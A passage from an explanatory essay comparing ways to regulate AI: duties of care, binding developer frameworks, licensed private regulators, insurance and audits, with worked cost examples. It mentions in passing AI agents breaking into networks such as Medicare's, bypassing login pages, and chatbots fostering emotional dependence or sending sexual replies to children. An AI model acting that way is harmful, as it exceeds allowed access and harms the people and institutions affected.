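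The main objection is that officials may not know enough to write good duties or to recognise a breach. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" His society represents technology workers, who would benefit from those jobs, but it's a fair question. A regulator without specialists would probably check whether a company had published a framework and leave the company to decide whether the framework was any good.

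A British parliamentary committee has proposed that ministers decide which risks society should accept, the country's AI Security Institute supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could demand outside verification of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Developers may show the institute more if it can't fine them, but the regulator would then depend on the institute to pass on what it finds.

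It is too early to judge the speed of Australia's plan. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care almost 25 months after Delia Rickard recommended it. The AI bill could move faster, because the Medicare break-in embarrassed the government and gave it a reason to hurry, but the bill might also reach parliament before its hardest definitions are settled.

### A general duty of care

Under a duty of care, parliament instead names the harms to prevent and each company works out how. Australia's Digital Duty of Care, which takes full effect in late 2027, is an example. Parliament amended the bill after the government published its September draft, so some details below may differ in the final Act.

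The draft's "reasonably practicable" test comes from workplace safety law. According to Mondaq, a company must weigh how likely and how serious a harm is, what it knows or ought to know about it, and which precautions are available. It must also consider whether a precaution's cost, or its effect on privacy, is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

Suppose a country applied the same test to AI agents. A developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a break-in that does $20 million of damage. Reviewing their records every day would cut that chance to 4%, so it would prevent an expected $1.2 million of damage:

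(0.10 − 0.04) × $20 million = $1.2 million

If the review costs $2 million, a company that simply compared costs with benefits wouldn't do it. Under the duty it probably would have to, because $2 million isn't grossly more than the $1.2 million benefit. It could probably refuse a $50 million review. The draft gave no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so a court would have to settle the cases in between.

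A company breaches the duty by failing to maintain adequate systems, so one bad reply from a chatbot wouldn't be enough. The regulator can seek a fine of up to A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The 5% limit applies to companies with a turnover above about A$2.2 billion. The blog networkaffects, which is hostile to the law, reports in *The Digital Power Grab Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* that a revised bill let eSafety generate AI material through undercover accounts to test whether a service can produce criminal content. The regulator could then test a chatbot without waiting for a parent to complain.

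Parliament added the right to sue after the September draft. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted by So (2026) in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, argues that regulators' fines alone may not change how the largest companies behave. Lawsuits could also uncover evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. But claimants still have to win, and Aashish Srivastava of Monash University told Information Age that much will depend on how the law defines breach, causation and recoverable harm. For example, a family suing over a companion chatbot might have to prove that the chatbot caused their daughter's illness, even if she was also unhappy at school.

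The strongest argument for a duty of care is that it makes the people who know the product responsible for managing its risks. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* quotes the government's explanation that providers are "best placed to manage risks" from their services. A company also can't defend an old filter by saying that an industry code from three years ago allowed it. If a better filter becomes available at a reasonable price, the company may have to adopt it without any renegotiation.

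However, a company may not know what the duty requires until it loses a case. David Brat, the US ambassador, argued that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The objection was predictable, since the US government opposes many foreign rules on American companies, but a cautious company might well block too much. A less cautious one might do little and wait. The Associated Press reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. That election will come within about a year of the duty taking effect, which gives companies a reason to postpone any expensive redesign.

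The duty is also narrower than it sounds. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, published an analysis arguing that the September draft would do little about risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, because it defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct. The gap is larger for frontier AI. The draft's list of serious harms, as Mondaq describes it, includes child exploitation, grooming, threats and terrorist material, but nothing that obviously covers an agent breaking into a hospital's network. The draft let the Minister add harms to the list, but the government removed that power after protests, according to networkaffects, so any addition now needs another Act. The change protects free speech from hasty ministerial decisions, but the law could take years to cover a new kind of AI misconduct.

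A legislature can instead write a specific rule about behaviour. China has prohibited AI companions that "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026). Companion services from companies such as ByteDance and Tencent then had to be evaluated before returning to the public. This is faster than waiting for a lawsuit, but evaluators still have to decide when friendliness becomes dependence.

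### Making developers keep their own promises

Several American states have turned the frameworks that developers used to publish voluntarily into legal obligations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 combines a similar obligation with audits.

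Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will spend two weeks trying to make each new model misbehave. If the developer stops the test after three days to beat a competitor's release, it breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone. An official doesn't have to decide how long the test should take, because the developer has already set its length.

This design can be put in place quickly. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, partly because nobody had to negotiate a common text and several developers already had frameworks. The design also lets each company draw on what it knows about its own models.

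But a company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. If its framework requires only "appropriate testing before release", the attorney general will struggle to prove that three days of testing was inappropriate. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law wouldn't have stopped it even if the pledge had been part of its statutory framework. The public would have learned about the change, which has some value, but only the weaker version would have bound Anthropic.

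The penalties are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer that broke several promises would owe more, but the total would approach the EU's maximum fine only after a great many violations.

Audits help detect violations. In the example, an auditor who could read the test records would see that the experts left after three days, while a complainant outside the company couldn't know. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework can't object that the framework was weak. A company that promises a three-day test and completes it would pass. To prevent that, the law would have to let the auditor or an official judge the framework itself, which again requires someone outside the company who knows enough to judge it.

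### Licensed private supervisors

Hadfield and Clark propose a market for regulation. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private companies to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, which writes detailed rules, inspects the developer and punishes breaches. If a regulator's clients cause too much harm, the government can suspend or revoke its licence, and the clients have to hire another regulator.

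Private regulators are attractive because they can pay for expertise that a government can't afford, and they compete to find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome. One might review agents' records with software, and another might station engineers in the developer's offices. If stationing engineers turned out to be unnecessary, developers would switch to the first regulator and save money without making anybody less safe.

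Developers might also switch to whichever regulator scrutinised them least. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. To address this problem, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and measure their results. That could work well for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients produced five times as many sexual replies to children as another's, a good sampling programme would soon detect the difference.

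It would work much less well for rare disasters. Suppose that careful regulators keep the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 2%. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95% for the careful regulators' clients, and
0.98⁵ ≈ 90% for the lax regulator's clients

The lax regulator doubles the danger, but nine times out of ten it will have the same clean record as its competitors and charge less. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which would require much of the expertise the government had hoped to buy.

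Under an early version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have received some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damaged property. Developers could have chosen whether to take part, which would have made the scheme easier for them to accept. But a weak certificate would have let a dangerous model onto the market and then made it harder for victims to win in court.

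AB 1405, which California's governor signed in September 2026, takes the more modest approach of registering AI auditors. With a register, companies and officials can see who is doing the audits, and a discredited auditor can find it harder to start again under a new name. But registration doesn't make an auditor independent if the developer can still choose and pay the auditor it prefers.

Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose a law requires a developer to carry $500 million of cover for catastrophic accidents. If the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year, it needs a premium of at least $10 million to break even. Daily reviews of the records of the developer's agents would cut that chance to 1%, so the insurer offers to halve the premium if the developer does them. The reviews cost $2 million and save $5 million,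 so the developer agrees without an order from a regulator. Under this law, a developer that no insurer will cover can't operate.

The example depends on the insurer knowing that the chance is 2%, and nobody has the history to calculate that for frontier models. An insurer also has no reason to worry about losses above its policy limit. If an accident could cause $50 billion of damage, an insurer with $500 million at stake would care about only 1% of it. And insurers respond only to harm that somebody can claim for. Nobody lost money in the Medicare break-in, so it would have cost an insurer very little.

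Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance won't reduce risk by itself. He suggests legally requiring developers to insure against catastrophes rather than routine accidents, preferably through a specialised insurer or one that the developers own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Shared ownership is promising because each developer would have money at stake in its competitors' safety, and would know better than most insurers what to look for. It would also put the industry in charge of supervising itself, so a public authority would still need to watch it.

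### Combining the designs

These designs can be combined, most obviously by setting a minimum duty in statute and leaving the technical detail to negotiation. Europe already does something like this, since the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the GPAI Code. The minimum addresses the main weakness of the Australian procedure by making delay less valuable.

The earlier example of a chatbot company shows how much. The company expected the regulator's standard to cost it $10 million a year, with an 80% chance that it would arrive after two years, and so would accept no code that cost more than $4.8 million a year. Now suppose a statutory minimum costs it $4 million a year from the first day, and continues if the standard never arrives. (The $10 million already includes the cost of the minimum.) The expected cost of letting the talks fail over five years becomes:

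2 × $4 million + 3 × (0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $4 million) = $34.4 million

That is about $6.9 million a year, so the company should accept a code that costs over 40% more than before. Children would also have some protection while the two sides argued. But a vague minimum duty might cost the company much less than $4 million, and would then do little to change the negotiations.

Companies' own frameworks combine well with limits set by others. Two developers under the GPAI Code can choose different danger thresholds for the same hacking test, and a law like SB 53 would hold each to its own threshold. If ministers set one threshold for both, as the British committee's proposal might allow, the developers could still choose their own safeguards, but the laxer one could no longer escape the limit by choosing a looser threshold. The government would need to update the threshold quickly as models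 improved, so it would make sense for parliament to delegate that job to a regulator.

A government short of specialists could use private auditors to enforce the duties it imposes on developers, provided the developers didn't choose the auditors. A two-year pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this. Esther Duflo and three other economists had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work checked by other inspectors. Auditors hired by the other factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. AI misconduct is much harder to measure than factory emissions, and the pool of qualified auditors is smaller, so random assignment might sometimes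 send a developer somebody who recently worked for a competitor. But paying auditors from a fund that all the developers contribute to would at least remove the auditors' fear of losing a client.

Compulsory incident reports would also make insurance more useful. If every developer had to report break-ins and near misses to one public body, insurers could compare companies on more than their reputations and charge the careless ones more. Insurers would still have to guess at the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, but they could learn which developers' agents regularly bypass login pages. A developer might then fix that problem to lower its premium, long before a regulator had finished investigating.
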